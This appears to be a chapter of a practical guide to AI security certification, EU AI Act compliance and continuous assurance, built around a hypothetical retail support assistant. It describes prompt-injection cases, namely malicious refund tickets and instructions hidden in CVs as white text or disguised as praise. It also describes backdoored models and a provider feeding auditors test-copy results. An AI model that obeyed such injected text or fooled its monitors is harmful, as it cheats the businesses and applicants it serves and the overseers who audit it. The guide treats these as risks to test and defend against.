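HITRUST's AI security certification is for organisations that deploy AI systems. A company adds it to one of HITRUST's general security assessments. A HITRUST-approved assessor firm validates the controls, then HITRUST reviews the work and issues the certificate. HITRUST therefore also combines several roles, although an outside firm gathers the evidence. The general assessment would be a lot of work for a small shop, but it also covers ordinary account security. AIUC-1 deliberately avoids duplicating account security standards, so it would do less to protect against one threat in the shop's threat model, an intruder with a stolen staff password.

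| | Object | Testing | Validity | Accreditation | Public detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | An organisation's AI management system | Interviews and records; no attacks on the model | Three years, with annual surveillance | A recognised accreditation body assesses the certifier | Usually the scope and the certifier; the standard itself costs money |
| AIUC-1 | One AI agent or product | Audit of controls, plus AIUC's attack tests at least every three months | 12 months, if the retests take place | AIUC accredits the auditors itself | All requirements; test results usually only in the report |
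| STAR for AI, Level 1 | The AI controls a company says it has | None from outside | No certificate; the registry shows the last renewal | None, because the company assesses itself | The company's entry in the registry |
| HITRUST AI security certification | A deployed AI system and the controls around it | An approved assessor validates the controls | One or two years, depending on the general assessment | HITRUST approves the assessors itself | Little about a particular system without the report |

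The shop's choice depends on what worries its customers. ISO/IEC 42001 addresses the worry that nobody is in charge of the assistant. AIUC-1, despite its conflict of interest, is more relevant if customers fear that someone will trick the assistant into paying out money. Sigman suggests that companies begin with ISO/IEC 42001 if their governance is mature, and with AIUC-1 if their technical safeguards are better than their paperwork, as the shop's are.

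### How a buyer should read a certificate

The buyer should first list the product, tools and data it intends to use and the actions the agent may take alone, then compare that list with the scope in the audit report. AIUC-1 certificates usually cover particular products rather than everything a company sells. The supplier chooses which agent to submit, and Zeltser notes that AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent". A scope described only as "the agent" usually won't cover what a customer uses.

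A platform's certificate needs especially careful reading. Limebear says companies that build agents on ElevenLabs' platform begin with up to 75% of AIUC-1's requirements already met. This saves work, since there is no reason to audit the same data centre again for each customer. But the remaining requirements may cover the customer's own database permissions and refund limits, where an attacker would do the most damage. AIUC itself says a provider's certificate doesn't show that a customer has configured and controlled its own use properly.

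The buyer should next ask which model versions the testers attacked, whether the product can switch to others, and whether every tool was active during the tests. If any of these has changed since the tests, the results are less relevant, though the change doesn't make the certificate false.

The pages that list exceptions are often the most informative. For each exception, the buyer should find out whether the supplier has fixed the problem and whether anyone has repeated the test that revealed it. The buyer should also look for optional requirements that the supplier left out, because these won't appear as failures.

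For AIUC-1, the buyer should ask for the results of the latest quarterly retest, including the number of attempts and successes for each kind of attack. ISO/IEC 42001 has no such retest, so the buyer can ask for the last surveillance report and, separately, for the supplier's own attack tests.

Finally, the buyer should check the certifier. Only AIUC can issue an AIUC-1 certificate, so the buyer should confirm the certificate with AIUC. The buyer can also ask whether the auditor had full accreditation. Sensiba, for instance, received provisional accreditation while it was still completing the witness audit required for full accreditation. For ISO/IEC 42001, the buyer should check with the accreditation body that the certifier is accredited for this standard.

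A registry entry can't replace these checks. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Alpharun* (2025), which covers an AI sales-coaching product, still showed an AIUC-1 entry dated 21 July 2025 about a year later. A certificate issued on that day would by then have been at or near its expiry date. Alpharun may have renewed it without updating the entry, so a buyer can't tell from the entry alone whether the certificate is current.

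### A sample certificate for the support assistant

Suppose the shop gets an AIUC-1 certificate in February and begins to license its assistant to other retailers. In October, a bookshop considers licensing the assistant to answer customers and pay small refunds automatically. The bookshop asks for the certificate, the audit report and the results of the latest retest.

| Check | What the bookshop finds | What it should do |
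|---|---|---|
| Scope | "Support assistant for online retail", running in the shop's own systems | Arrange a test with its own order database, permissions and refund limits |
| Model and tools | AIUC tested the February model, and the refund tool could only propose refunds; the host has replaced the model twice since | Ask for tests of the current model with the tool able to pay |
| Exceptions | A test ticket retrieved another customer's archived complaint; the shop corrected the permissions, but nobody repeated the test | Ask for the repeated test before connecting any customer data |
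| Latest retest | On 20 April, 3 of 400 malicious tickets led the assistant to propose an undeserved refund | Ask for the retest that was due by 20 July |
| Certifier | AIUC confirms that it issued the certificate; the auditor had provisional accreditation | Ask whether full accreditation followed |

The certificate is genuine, and its printed expiry date is still months away. But the documents don't include the retest due in July, so the bookshop can't tell from them whether the certificate is still valid. It should ask AIUC rather than the shop.

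The April result also doesn't show that the assistant meets the shop's own limit of 1%. Three of 400 attempts succeeded, a rate of 0.75%, but the 95% upper bound is about 1.9%. In the bookshop's planned setup, those three proposals would have been actual payments.

The bookshop could still use this vendor. Once someone has repeated the test on archived tickets, it could start with an assistant that drafts replies and proposes refunds for staff to approve. It could allow automatic refunds later if tests in its own installation go well. The contract could require the vendor to send every retest report within ten days and to tell the bookshop at once if AIUC suspends the certificate.

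## Showing compliance with European law

None of the certificates that the shop considered is compulsory, but some AI systems will need a conformity assessment before their makers can sell them in the European Union. The EU's AI Act calls these systems high-risk and divides them into two groups. The first consists of the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as screening job applicants or judging whether someone deserves credit. The second involves products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices and lifts. An AI system belongs to this group if it is the product itself or a safety component of it, and the product needs an outside assessment.

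The duty falls mainly on the provider, the company that develops a system (or has someone else develop it) and puts it on the market under its own name.

### What Article 15 requires

The security requirement is in Article 15. According to the European Commission's page *Article 15*, high-risk systems must withstand attempts by outsiders to change their use, output or performance by exploiting weaknesses. Where appropriate, providers need measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control data poisoning, model poisoning (tampering with pre-trained components), adversarial examples, confidentiality attacks and model flaws.

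Prompt injection isn't on the list, but an injected instruction arguably fits the article's description of adversarial examples as inputs "designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". The general duty should cover it in any case, because the attacker alters the system's outputs.

Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of cybersecurity but sets no limit on how often attacks may succeed. Providers must declare their system's accuracy in the instructions for use, but they need not declare an attack success rate. The Commission must encourage benchmarks for accuracy and robustness, but that provision doesn't mention cybersecurity. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify legal shortcomings in these provisions and note that researchers have paid them little attention.

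### How a standard gets legal force

In EU product law, legislators write "essential requirements" and leave the technical detail to harmonised standards, as the European Ombudsman explains. The law has worked this way since 1985. A harmonised standard is one that a European standards organisation writes at the Commission's request to support a particular law.

A provider that follows such a standard can gain a presumption of conformity. The burden of proof then shifts from the provider to the authorities, who have to show that the system breaks the law. Under Article 40, the presumption applies only to the legal requirements that the standard covers, and only if a reference to the standard has been published in the EU's Official Journal (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 40*). The European Commission reviews whether the standard accurately reflects the law before publishing that reference,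 according to its *General FAQ*.

Publishing a standard is not enough to give providers who follow it a presumption of conformity with the AI Act. CEN and CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced on 30 July the publication of the first European Standard for the Act, which covers providers' quality management systems. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, it became applicable as a harmonised standard only on 14 October, after a Commission decision appeared in the Official Journal.

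EN 304 223, the ETSI standard that the shop uses as its baseline, doesn't appear to give one either. *From policy to practice* (2026), a CEN and CENELEC training presentation, makes clear that a standard can be referenced in the Official Journal only if the Commission has requested it. The Commission sent its request for cybersecurity under the AI Act to CEN and CENELEC, not to ETSI. A provider that met all 49 mandatory provisions of EN 304 223 would have useful evidence, but would itself have to explain how that evidence satisfies Article 15.

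An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate has the same weakness. The European Commission considers the standard's goals and definitions inconsistent with the quality management system that the Act requires, so it asked for EN 18286.

### The cybersecurity standard in draft

CEN and CENELEC's *prEN 18282* (2026) is the draft standard meant to support Article 15(5). According to its cover, it should not be referred to as a European Standard. For each of the five problems in Article 15, the draft has separate clauses on prevention, detection, response, resolution and control. Other clauses cover threats to generative models, adversarial testing, the attacker's assumed knowledge and acceptance criteria.

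Even the finished standard will leave providers some discretion. Where a technique isn't "reasonably attainable", the draft allows them to use another measure and justify it in their documentation. The draft also excludes conventional security, such as protection of the servers, although the Act's recital on cybersecurity says providers should take the underlying infrastructure into account as appropriate (artificialintelligenceact.eu). A provider that relied on prEN 18282 alone could therefore fail to protect against stolen passwords, and it would have no presumption of conformity for that part of its security.

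National standards bodies commented and voted on the draft in a public enquiry, which closed in July according to the Serbian standards institute's *naSRPS EN 18282:2026* (ISS, 2026). CEN and CENELEC don't appear to have published the standard since. They may be able to skip the usual final vote, because they adopted a temporary measure that allows this for AI standards after a positive enquiry (CEN and CENELEC, 2025). Skipping the vote would save time, but comments from the enquiry would have to wait for the next version, so the first edition could contain faults that reviewers have already pointed out.

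EN 18286 took just under a year to go from the start of its enquiry to being referenced in the Official Journal. At the same pace, prEN 18282 would be referenced there in spring 2027. The Commission could also write its own "common specifications" under Article 41.

### Cybersecurity certificates and the Cyber Resilience Act

Article 42 offers two other ways to show compliance with Article 15. The first is a certificate or statement of conformity from a cybersecurity scheme that was set up under the EU's Cybersecurity Act and is referenced in the Official Journal. The system is then presumed to comply, but only with the requirements that the certificate or statement covers (European Commission's *Article 42*). AIUC-1 and SOC 2 don't count, however good their tests are, because they are private schemes.

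The second way is through the Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for "products with digital elements", meaning hardware and software that connect to a device or network. It covers AI products on the same terms as any others. The Act would normally cover a program that an employer installs on its own computers, but it generally doesn't cover a service that customers reach only through a website, unless the service does remote processing that a covered product needs. As adopted in 2024, the law applies in full from 11 December 2027.

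Under the new Article 42(3), a high-risk AI system that also falls under the Cyber Resilience Act and meets that Act's essential requirements counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15. This is subject to conditions in the Cyber Resilience Act. According to a recital in the amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the rule applies only in so far as the manufacturer's declaration of conformity covers the requirements of Article 15. A declaration about secure updates and access control, for example, wouldn't show whether someone could poison the training data. The rule doesn't cover accuracy or robustness, which the provider has to show separately.

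Standards for the Cyber Resilience Act are unfinished too. CYS, Cyprus's standards body, listed two general ones for a formal vote with the date 9 October 2026.

### The dates now in force

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The amending regulation, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because the standards and the national authorities weren't ready.

| Date | What happens |
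|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The Digital Omnibus enters into force |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules apply to the uses in Annex III |
| 28 January 2028 | Deadline for assessment bodies already approved under product laws to apply for designation under the AI Act |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules apply to AI in regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply |

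A system already on the market when the rules for it start to apply can stay there without an assessment until its design changes significantly. The European Parliament and Council specify that if one unit was lawfully sold before then, later units of the same type and model are treated the same way. A provider could therefore launch a product in November 2027 and go on selling it for years. The exemption is less useful for a system built on a language model, because the provider will probably want to replace the model before long, and that may well be a significant change. Buyers should ask when the provider first sold the design and what has changed since.

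### Two routes to conformity

Article 43 determines who does the assessment. In the first route, internal control, the provider assesses itself. In the second, the provider applies to a notified body, an organisation that a member state has designated to carry out assessments.

| System | Route |
|---|---|
| Biometrics (Annex III, point 1) | The provider may choose if it has applied harmonised standards or common specifications; otherwise a notified body |
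| Other Annex III uses (points 2 to 8), such as recruitment, education and credit | Internal control |
| AI in regulated products | The procedure in the product's own law, with the AI requirements added |

The lack of a cybersecurity standard therefore matters most for biometrics. On a plain reading of the European Commission's *Article 43*, a provider of face-recognition software must use a notified body until it can apply a harmonised standard or common specification. The recruitment provider assesses itself whether or not a standard exists.

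The Digital Omnibus clarifies that a manufacturer can add high-risk AI to a regulated product without having to use a notified body if the product's own law lets the manufacturer rely on harmonised standards instead. The manufacturer must also have applied harmonised standards or common specifications that cover all the AI Act's requirements for the system.

### A system that screens job applicants

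Suppose a small software company sells a system that reads CVs and proposes a shortlist. Point 4 of Annex III covers recruitment, including analysing and filtering job applications, so the company has to use internal control.

It first prepares a technical file. The Act's Annex IV, which ETO Agora reproduces in its collection of AI laws, has only one item devoted to security, the "cybersecurity measures put in place". Other items also bear on security, including:

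- the system's architecture, and any pre-trained models or tools from other companies
- where the training data came from and how the provider selected it
- the risk management system
- test methods and results, with dated and signed reports
- the harmonised standards applied or, if there are none, a detailed description of how the system meets the requirements

EN 304 223 could go under the last item. Small companies may use a simplified form, which notified bodies must accept.

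To show compliance with Article 15, the company should go through the five problems one by one in its file, even if a list of only firewalls and passwords might seem to satisfy the security item.

| Problem in Article 15 | What it could mean here | Evidence for the file |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | An employer's staff falsify past hiring decisions that the company uses for training | The source of each data set, approvals for changes, and a comparison of the model with and without each employer's data |
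| Model poisoning | The language model that the company downloaded contains a hidden trigger | The model's source and hash, and tests before use |
| Adversarial examples | An applicant hides "put this candidate first" in white text | Results for the same CVs with and without the instruction |
| Confidentiality attacks | One employer extracts another's applicants | Database permissions and attempts to get past them |
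| Model flaws | The system gives a high score to a file it can't read | Tests with damaged and empty files |

To test the hidden instructions, the company could take 1,000 CVs that the system rejected, add an instruction to each and count how many reach the shortlist. If it uses the shop's limit for malicious tickets, 1% at 95% confidence, it can again allow at most four shortlisted CVs. It should also resubmit the 1,000 CVs unchanged, because the model's answers vary and a few may get through on a second try. The company chooses the 1% limit itself, and Article 15 does not rule out 5% if the company can argue that this is appropriate.

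Under the internal control procedure in Annex VI, the company then verifies that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements, examines the technical file to see whether the product complies, and confirms that its development process and its plan for monitoring after sale match the file. The Act allows the people who built the system to do these checks. The company signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE marking and registers the system in an EU database. No outsider has to read the file before the first sale, though an authority can ask for it later.

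### The same system before a notified body

The Commission can move recruitment systems to the second route. If it did, the company would apply to a notified body of its choice, which would examine the quality management system and the technical file.

The European Commission's *Annex VII* lets the notified body see the training and test data and ask for more evidence or further tests. If the body isn't satisfied with the company's tests, it must run adequate tests itself. It can examine the trained model only after other reasonable means have proved insufficient. If it approves the system, it issues a certificate, carries out periodic audits and must assess changes that could affect compliance.

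Suppose the certifying body's tester notices that the company tried only instructions hidden in white text. The tester instead writes visible instructions disguised as praise from a former manager, and 9 of 300 rejected CVs reach the shortlist. If the true rate were 1%, a result this bad would occur less than once in 200 such tests. The body should refuse the certificate until the company has fixed the problem and passed a new test.

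A less skilled body might have found the white-text results satisfactory. It would then have had no duty to run attacks of its own, and the company would have received a certificate for the same vulnerable system.

A substantial modification requires a new assessment on either route. If a system continues to learn after sale, changes that the provider planned and documented in the first assessment don't count as substantial.

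### Why the support assistant probably falls outside

Annex III does not list answering shoppers' questions or paying small refunds. The assistant also isn't a safety component. The Digital Omnibus now excludes from that category systems used solely for purposes such as user assistance or service efficiency, unless their failure would endanger health or safety. The shop therefore needs no conformity assessment under the high-risk rules, though other duties apply, such as making sure customers know they are dealing with an AI system.

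A new feature could change this. If the assistant began to decide which customers may pay in instalments, it might be evaluating their creditworthiness, which Annex III lists. The shop should check the annex whenever it gives the assistant a new task.

The Cyber Resilience Act probably doesn't apply either while the shop runs the assistant on its own systems, even if other retailers pay to use it. If the shop sold them a version to install, it would probably become a manufacturer under that law. The shop can use prEN 18282 voluntarily once the standard is final, since the draft allows for systems that aren't high-risk.

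### Is self-assessment enough?

One reason the AI Act's recitals give for self-assessment is that existing certifiers' experience is in product safety, where the risks are different. The recitals describe the limit on outside assessment as suitable for "an initial phase". Two other arguments for self-assessment are that a provider knows its system best and that it risks a fine if it signs a false declaration.

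Assessment capacity is a serious constraint. In a made-up example, 2,000 recruitment, education and credit systems that each needed 40 days of expert work would occupy about 360 full-time assessors for a year. Few people can both attack a language model and assess a quality manual, and those who can are in demand elsewhere. The Digital Omnibus cites delays in setting up national assessment frameworks as a reason for postponing the rules.

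The amendments are meant to increase the number of bodies that can assess AI systems. Bodies already approved to assess products such as medical devices may assess the AI in those products before being designated under the AI Act, if an earlier check covered their independence and competence. A new list of codes records which products, biometric uses and AI technologies each designated body may assess.

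Critics of self-assessment can cite auditors' findings. Schweighofer and colleagues saw developers use test sets that were too small and overlook deliberate attacks. Security is also poorly suited to self-assessment because failures can stay hidden. An employer may notice that a screening system keeps proposing unsuitable people, but a qualified applicant who lost a place to someone with hidden white text in their CV will probably never find out.

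A notified body wouldn't remove every conflict of interest, since the provider usually chooses and pays it. The Digital Omnibus makes the Commission responsible for any outside assessment of certain systems, including biometric ones built on the provider's own general-purpose model. The Commission entrusts the work to a notified body, which acts on its behalf, but the provider still pays.

The critics are probably right about security testing, but the defenders are right that a full outside assessment of every Annex III system isn't feasible yet. The Act allows a compromise, because the Commission can extend "parts" of the second route rather than all of it. It must first weigh how well internal control works and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. It could start by having outsiders test resistance to attack and leave the rest of the file to the provider.

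## Building a continuing assurance programme

The three problems that auditors found in the support assistant in November all came from routine work: a new archive in April, an urgent prompt edit on a Sunday and the renewal of the host's contract in July. The shop could have passed an audit in March and still had all three problems by August.

An assurance programme makes security checks part of the ordinary work on an AI system. For example, the task of adding an archive isn't finished until someone has checked who can read it and recorded the result.

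### From design to operation

ETSI's baseline, EN 304 223, applies before a system exists. An organisation deciding whether to create an AI system has to document the need for it, the security risks and ways to reduce them. For the shop, this is the easiest time to ask whether the assistant should be able to pay refunds. ETSI also requires Developers to manage the risks of functions that a system doesn't need. If the host's model can read images but the shop only needs text, the shop's software can remove images from tickets so that attackers can't use them to give the model hidden instructions.

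The shop has the most influence over a supplier before it signs a contract. At that point it can ask for fixed model versions, advance notice of changes and prompt reports of incidents. If it chooses a poorly documented component, the standard requires it to justify the choice in writing, assess and reduce the risk with added controls, and share the documentation with users. Some buyers will probably look for a better component once they have to write that justification.

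The same standard requires a fresh risk review whenever someone adds or changes a setting, at any stage of the system's life. Operators must also test their incident and recovery plans, and ETSI recommends that they be able to restore a "known good state", an earlier version that they trust.

### A first year for the support assistant

If the shop could start again, its first year might look like this:

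| Month | Step | Owner | Decision | Evidence it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Describe the need, the risks and the powers the assistant would have | Head of customer service | Go ahead or drop the idea | Signed record of the reasons and the rejected options |
| 2 | Compare hosts | Purchasing manager, with the security lead | Sign, negotiate or look elsewhere | Notes on each host's reports; contract terms on versions and notice |
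| 3–4 | Write the threat model, requirements and tests; build the tools with their limits and logs | Lead engineer | Which tools and data the assistant gets | Threat model, list of permissions, first log entries |
| 5 | Attack a test copy | Outside tester | Which findings block the launch | Attack results, with model and prompt versions |
| 6 | Launch the assistant with drafts and proposed refunds only | Head of customer service | Launch or fix problems first | Signed release record that lists open problems |
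| 7–8 | Compare proposed refunds with what staff decide | Finance director | Whether the assistant may pay up to 50 euros itself | Two months of proposals; an exception with an expiry date |
| 9 | Rehearse an incident and restore the last good version | Security lead | Whether recovery is fast enough | Timings and a list of repairs |
| 10–12 | Have someone who doesn't run the assistant audit it | Managing director | Continue, restrict or stop | Findings, corrections and repeated tests |

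One person in a small organisation may hold several of these roles, but whoever builds a change shouldn't be the only person who approves it. The owners also need real authority. For example, a head of customer service who has already promised the board a June launch can't easily decide against it.

Launching in stages gives the finance director evidence for a decision. At the shop's usual volume, two months would produce about 1,900 proposals for small refunds. If staff found none of them wrong, the 95% upper bound on the error rate would be about 0.16%. That bound would hold only for ordinary customers, and only if staff checked the proposals carefully, so the finance director would still need the attack tests.

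### What the shop can add later

Companies often add security controls to a finished system, sometimes only because an audit is coming. How well this works depends on the control.

| Control | Built in at the start | Added a year later | What the shop can't recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool permissions | Each tool gets its own narrow account | Engineers narrow a broad account and repair whatever relied on it | Data already leaked and money already paid |
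| Records of where data came from | Staff record the source and date when data arrives | Staff search backups and old emails | The origin of data that no surviving record mentions |
| Logging | The log covers every event from the first day | The log covers events from now on | Past events that no other system recorded |

Permissions are the easiest of the three to add late. In November the shop blocked the search tool from the archive on the day it received the draft findings. The work would have been harder if six features had shared one account with full access to the database, because an engineer would have had to find out which features broke when that access was narrowed. Once the permissions are narrow, they protect customers as well as if the shop had set them at the start.

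Developers may be unable to reconstruct missing records of training data. ETSI warns that they are likely to discover poisoned data only after training, if at all. It therefore requires them to document how they obtained public training data, and recommends recording at least the source and the date and time. Suppose researchers report that attackers altered certain web pages between 3 and 9 May. A developer with these records can check whether it copied those pages that week. A developer that kept the data but no records can search for the altered text if the researchers have published it. A developer that kept neither must retrain the model on data it trusts or accept the risk.

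The shop is in a better position because it doesn't train a model and has only a few hundred help articles. If it doesn't know who wrote them, its staff can read and approve every article again, which they couldn't do with billions of words of training text.

Missing logs are also hard to replace. If the shop had started logging record searches only in November, it would know that the archive had been exposed since April but not which complaints the assistant had retrieved before logging began. It could search its past replies for other customers' names, which would find some leaks but miss any sent another way, such as through the refund tool's free-text field. An auditor who wants six months of records would also have to wait until May.

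Logs can contain personal data, which the shop then has to protect and eventually delete. Even so, a shop that is short of time should start with logs and records of data sources. It can tighten most permissions later, but not those where one failure would do serious harm, such as access to other customers' data.

### Do late fixes cost 100 times more?

Advocates of early security work often claim that late fixes cost far more than early ones. *Security-First Approach to API Pipeline Development with Zero-Trust Architecture* (2026), for example, states that a vulnerability can cost 10 to 100 times more to fix after deployment than during coding.

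In a well-known version of the claim, an error that costs 1 unit to correct during design supposedly costs 6.5 just before testing, 15 during testing and 60 to 100 after release. According to *Rubric*, an online note on these figures, the textbook author Pressman cited IBM course notes from 1981 as the source. The newsletter Computer Things, citing an exhaustive search by Laurent Bossavit, reports that the IBM study usually credited with such figures doesn't exist.

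Data from 171 software projects between 2006 and 2014 show no general tendency for errors to take longer to fix the later they are found. The median design error took 11 minutes to fix if the team found it in a design review and 13 minutes if they found it in system testing. For errors in the requirements, the median rose from 13 minutes in a requirements review to 24 in system testing. The largest increase for any kind of error was about threefold, and most of the differences were too small to distinguish from chance.

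All these teams used the same disciplined development method, and most of their projects were small. The data also stop before delivery, so they can't show how much a fix costs after release. However, earlier studies that reported a steep rise in this cost found much of the increase before delivery, where these projects show almost none.

Some evidence supports a milder version of the claim. *A literature survey of the quality economics of defect-detection techniques* (2016) concludes that defects cost significantly more to remove in later phases. One reason is that a test reveals only a failure, and someone then has to find the fault that caused it. Finding the fault may well be harder with a language model, because a leaked address could come from the search tool, a help article or an earlier message in the conversation.

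Fixes can also take a long time to reach systems already in use. *After Cheap Discovery* (2026) cites figures from the telecoms company Verizon on a catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit. Organisations fully fixed 26% of them in 2025, down from 38% the year before, and the median time to a full fix rose from 32 to 43 days. These figures measure how long organisations remain exposed and don't show that late fixes take more work.

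Early checks also cost money, as ACCU's *Increase in defect fixing costs with distance from original mistake* points out. Suppose a company spends four hours reviewing the permissions of each new tool, and one review in twenty finds a fault that takes four hours to correct. Twenty reviews take 80 hours, but if correcting the fault after release would take 40 hours, they save only 36 hours of repair work. They save labour overall only if the late repair would take more than 84 hours, 21 times as long as the early one.

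The reviews may still be worth doing, because the fault could expose thousands of customers' records before anyone fixes it. The company should estimate that harm instead of justifying the reviews with a doubtful multiplier for repair costs.

### Continuous auditing

Software can do part of the checking between audits. ETSI TS 104 008, the specification that contains the leakage example, sets out a method for this. The company puts its requirements, metrics and thresholds into a machine-readable file. The software then collects measurements, compares them with the thresholds, updates the system's conformity status and writes a report.

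When it launched the specification, ETSI (2026) argued that audits at a single point in time "are no longer sufficient" for systems that keep changing. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, likewise calls for continuous monitoring with machine-readable evidence. ETSI acknowledges that the AI Act doesn't explicitly require continuous assessment, but expects future harmonised standards to do so.

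Each round of checks needs a trigger. Some triggers are planned, such as a weekly schedule or a system update, and others respond to events such as a drop in performance or a security anomaly. Deploying a new model always starts a round.

An organisation has to meet four prerequisites before it uses the method:

- It knows which requirements apply to the system, how the law classifies its risk and what earlier assessments found. It also trains its staff to understand AI.
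- It has people who understand the system and can turn requirements into metrics.
- It has the technology to monitor the system continuously, and it knows established audit methods.
- It can manage risks and consult the people affected, and each system has a named owner with the authority to spend money and accept risks.

A small organisation probably can't meet all of these in its first year. It could still automate two or three checks, such as a daily comparison of database permissions with the approved list, without claiming to follow the specification.

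Stakeholders in the system still have to review and approve the metrics and measurements before the first round and again after any significant change. They also have to review the reports, which they do much more often.

ETSI describes three paths from a report to a statement of conformity and defines three roles: the auditee, the auditing party and the body that makes the statement.

| Path | Who judges the report | What comes out |
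|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment | The provider, which holds all three roles | A conformity status that the provider records and announces |
| Third-party assessment | An outside body with access to the report and the evidence | Usually that body's opinion or report |
| Certification | An accredited certification body, which audits a report from one of the other paths | A certificate, or its withdrawal |

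The certification path could lead to what ETSI calls a "living certificate". The certifier's software would read the provider's evidence as it arrives and could renew or revoke the certificate automatically. The provider would be liable for the integrity of the evidence, and the certifier for an impartial and correct decision.

On all three paths, the auditee runs the measurements. A provider could therefore, by mistake or on purpose, send a certifier a stream of perfect results from a test copy that no customer uses. The certifier should sometimes collect its own evidence, for example by sending tickets from an ordinary customer account and checking that they appear in the provider's logs.

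Evidence from a running system includes logs, inputs and outputs, configuration files, change records and incident reports. The specification also lists the weights of the model in use, which the shop can't supply because the host keeps them. For such cases, ETSI allows one assessment to draw on another. The shop's software would query the host's results and include them in its own report. The host would have to offer such a connection, and the shop would be trusting the host's measurements.

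The company also has to decide how long to keep its evidence. In the leakage example, it keeps measurement results for 180 days. If an auditor arrived in January to examine the previous year, the evidence from the first half could already be gone. The company should keep results for at least the audit period plus the time the audit takes, perhaps 15 months in total.

The system gets or keeps its conformity status if the measurements meet the thresholds; otherwise, the company must revoke or adjust the status. The amount of detail shared depends on the reader, so a certifier sees test protocols and logs, while the public might see only a summary.

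### When the drift index reaches 0.27

ETSI's other worked example shows what happens after a failure. A fictional company has a model that forecasts demand for thousands of products at an online retailer. If shoppers' habits change, current data stop resembling the data the model learned from. This is called data drift, and it may make the forecasts worse.

The company measures drift every day with the Population Stability Index. The usual formula divides the data into categories and compares each category's share now with its share in the training data:

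Index = sum over all categories of (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

The shop could calculate the same index for its tickets. Suppose 50% of tickets in spring were about deliveries, 30% about returns and 20% about other things, and by November the shares of deliveries and returns had swapped. Deliveries contribute (0.3 − 0.5) × ln(0.3/0.5), or about 0.102. Returns contribute the same amount and the other tickets contribute nothing, so the index is about 0.204.

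ETSI cites a common rule that index values below 0.1 are stable, values from 0.1 to 0.25 indicate moderate drift, and higher values indicate major drift. The company in the example sets its limit at 0.20. On 7 August 2025, it reports an index of 0.27 and three consecutive days above the limit. The report records a nonconformity, changes the system's status to "non-conformant (temporary)", and gives the company until 15 August to retrain the model on recent data and update how it scales the model's inputs.

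A dated correction is much better than a red status on a dashboard, but the example doesn't cover what the retailer should do with the forecasts until 15 August. It could order smaller quantities or have a person check the largest orders.

The company could also close the nonconformity too easily. Once it retrains the model on recent data, it will compare new data with that recent data, so the index will probably fall even if the forecasts have become worse. It should also compare the new model's forecasts with actual sales from weeks that it didn't use for training. Before retraining, it should check where the recent data came from, because an attacker who placed thousands of fake orders might have caused the drift.

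The index is also nearly useless for detecting attacks on the support assistant. If 200 malicious refund requests replaced delivery tickets in a month with 10,000 tickets, deliveries would fall from 50% to 48% and returns would rise from 30% to 32%, but the index would be only about 0.002.

### Changes, tests and release decisions

A programme has to determine in advance which changes trigger which tests, because people who want to release something today will tend to regard their change as minor. The shop might use these rules:

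| Change | What it triggers | Who may approve release |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | 1,000 malicious tickets, the leak tests and a sample of ordinary tickets | Head of customer service and security lead together |
| Prompt edit | 1,000 malicious tickets, and ordinary tickets on the subject of the edit | A second trained employee, with someone on call at weekends |
| New tool | A revised threat model, direct calls to the tool without the model, and several days with a skilled tester | Security lead, plus the finance director if the tool can move money |
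| New data source | A check of who can read and change it, requests for other people's records, and a search for hidden instructions | Security lead and the person responsible for the data |
| New attack | An attempt to reproduce it on the test copy, with several variants | Security lead may restrict the assistant at once; head of customer service and security lead together may lift the restriction |
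| Incident | A return to the last good version, a reproduction of the attack, and tests of the fix against new variants | Security lead and someone who didn't write the fix |

The rule for new data sources would probably have caught the archive leak in April. For changes like the Sunday edit, the shop needs an emergency procedure that people will use. It could let anyone on duty remove one of the assistant's powers, such as automatic refunds, but let only the named approvers restore it.

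The shop can't always refuse a change. If the host retires a model version, the shop has to move to another one by a certain date. If the new version fails the tests, the shop can let the assistant draft replies but not pay refunds until the shop finds a solution.

*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends checking the fastest-changing parts of a system continuously. After a material change, the certificate would be flagged or downgraded until a review is complete. But the field has not yet agreed which changes are material. Small changes can also add up, and the assistant used 61 different prompts in six months.

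The shop can avoid the question for prompts by testing every edit. At one cent per attempt, 1,000 attempts on each of 61 prompts would cost 610 euros. A smaller test would be cheaper but more disruptive. About 300 attempts with no successful attack would be enough to show a success rate below 1%. But if the true rate were 0.1%, well within the limit, at least one attack would succeed in about a quarter of these tests. The shop would wrongly block about 16 of the 61 prompts, and staff would soon learn to override the test. With 1,000 attempts and up to four successes allowed, an assistant with the same 0.1% rate would pass more than 99% of the time.

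Someone then has to combine the results into a decision. Lupo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous Assurance of Agentic Security Auditors for Software Delivery Decision Gates*, built a prototype for release gates, the points at which a company accepts or blocks a change to its software. It links each piece of evidence to the model and settings that produced it, and then applies these rules:

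- If required evidence is missing or comes from another configuration, the verdict is "inconclusive".
- If a mandatory check fails or a result misses its threshold, the verdict is "fail", whatever the average score.
- If only an optional check fails, the verdict is "pass with exceptions", and the exceptions stay attached to it.

The company decides in advance whether an inconclusive verdict blocks the change or allows it with a recorded exception. When Lupo and colleagues switched from one OpenAI model to another, the prototype stopped counting evidence from the old model. A new model would likewise invalidate the shop's attack results, but not the evidence about the refund tool's code or the database permissions, which don't depend on the model.

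The prototype took at most 1.1 milliseconds to update a verdict for one gate and 1.62 seconds for 1,000 gates. These times come from a single computer and 80 stored runs, and they exclude the checks. Updating verdicts is unlikely to slow a release, because the shop would mostly be waiting for its attack tests and for people to make decisions.

### How programmes fail

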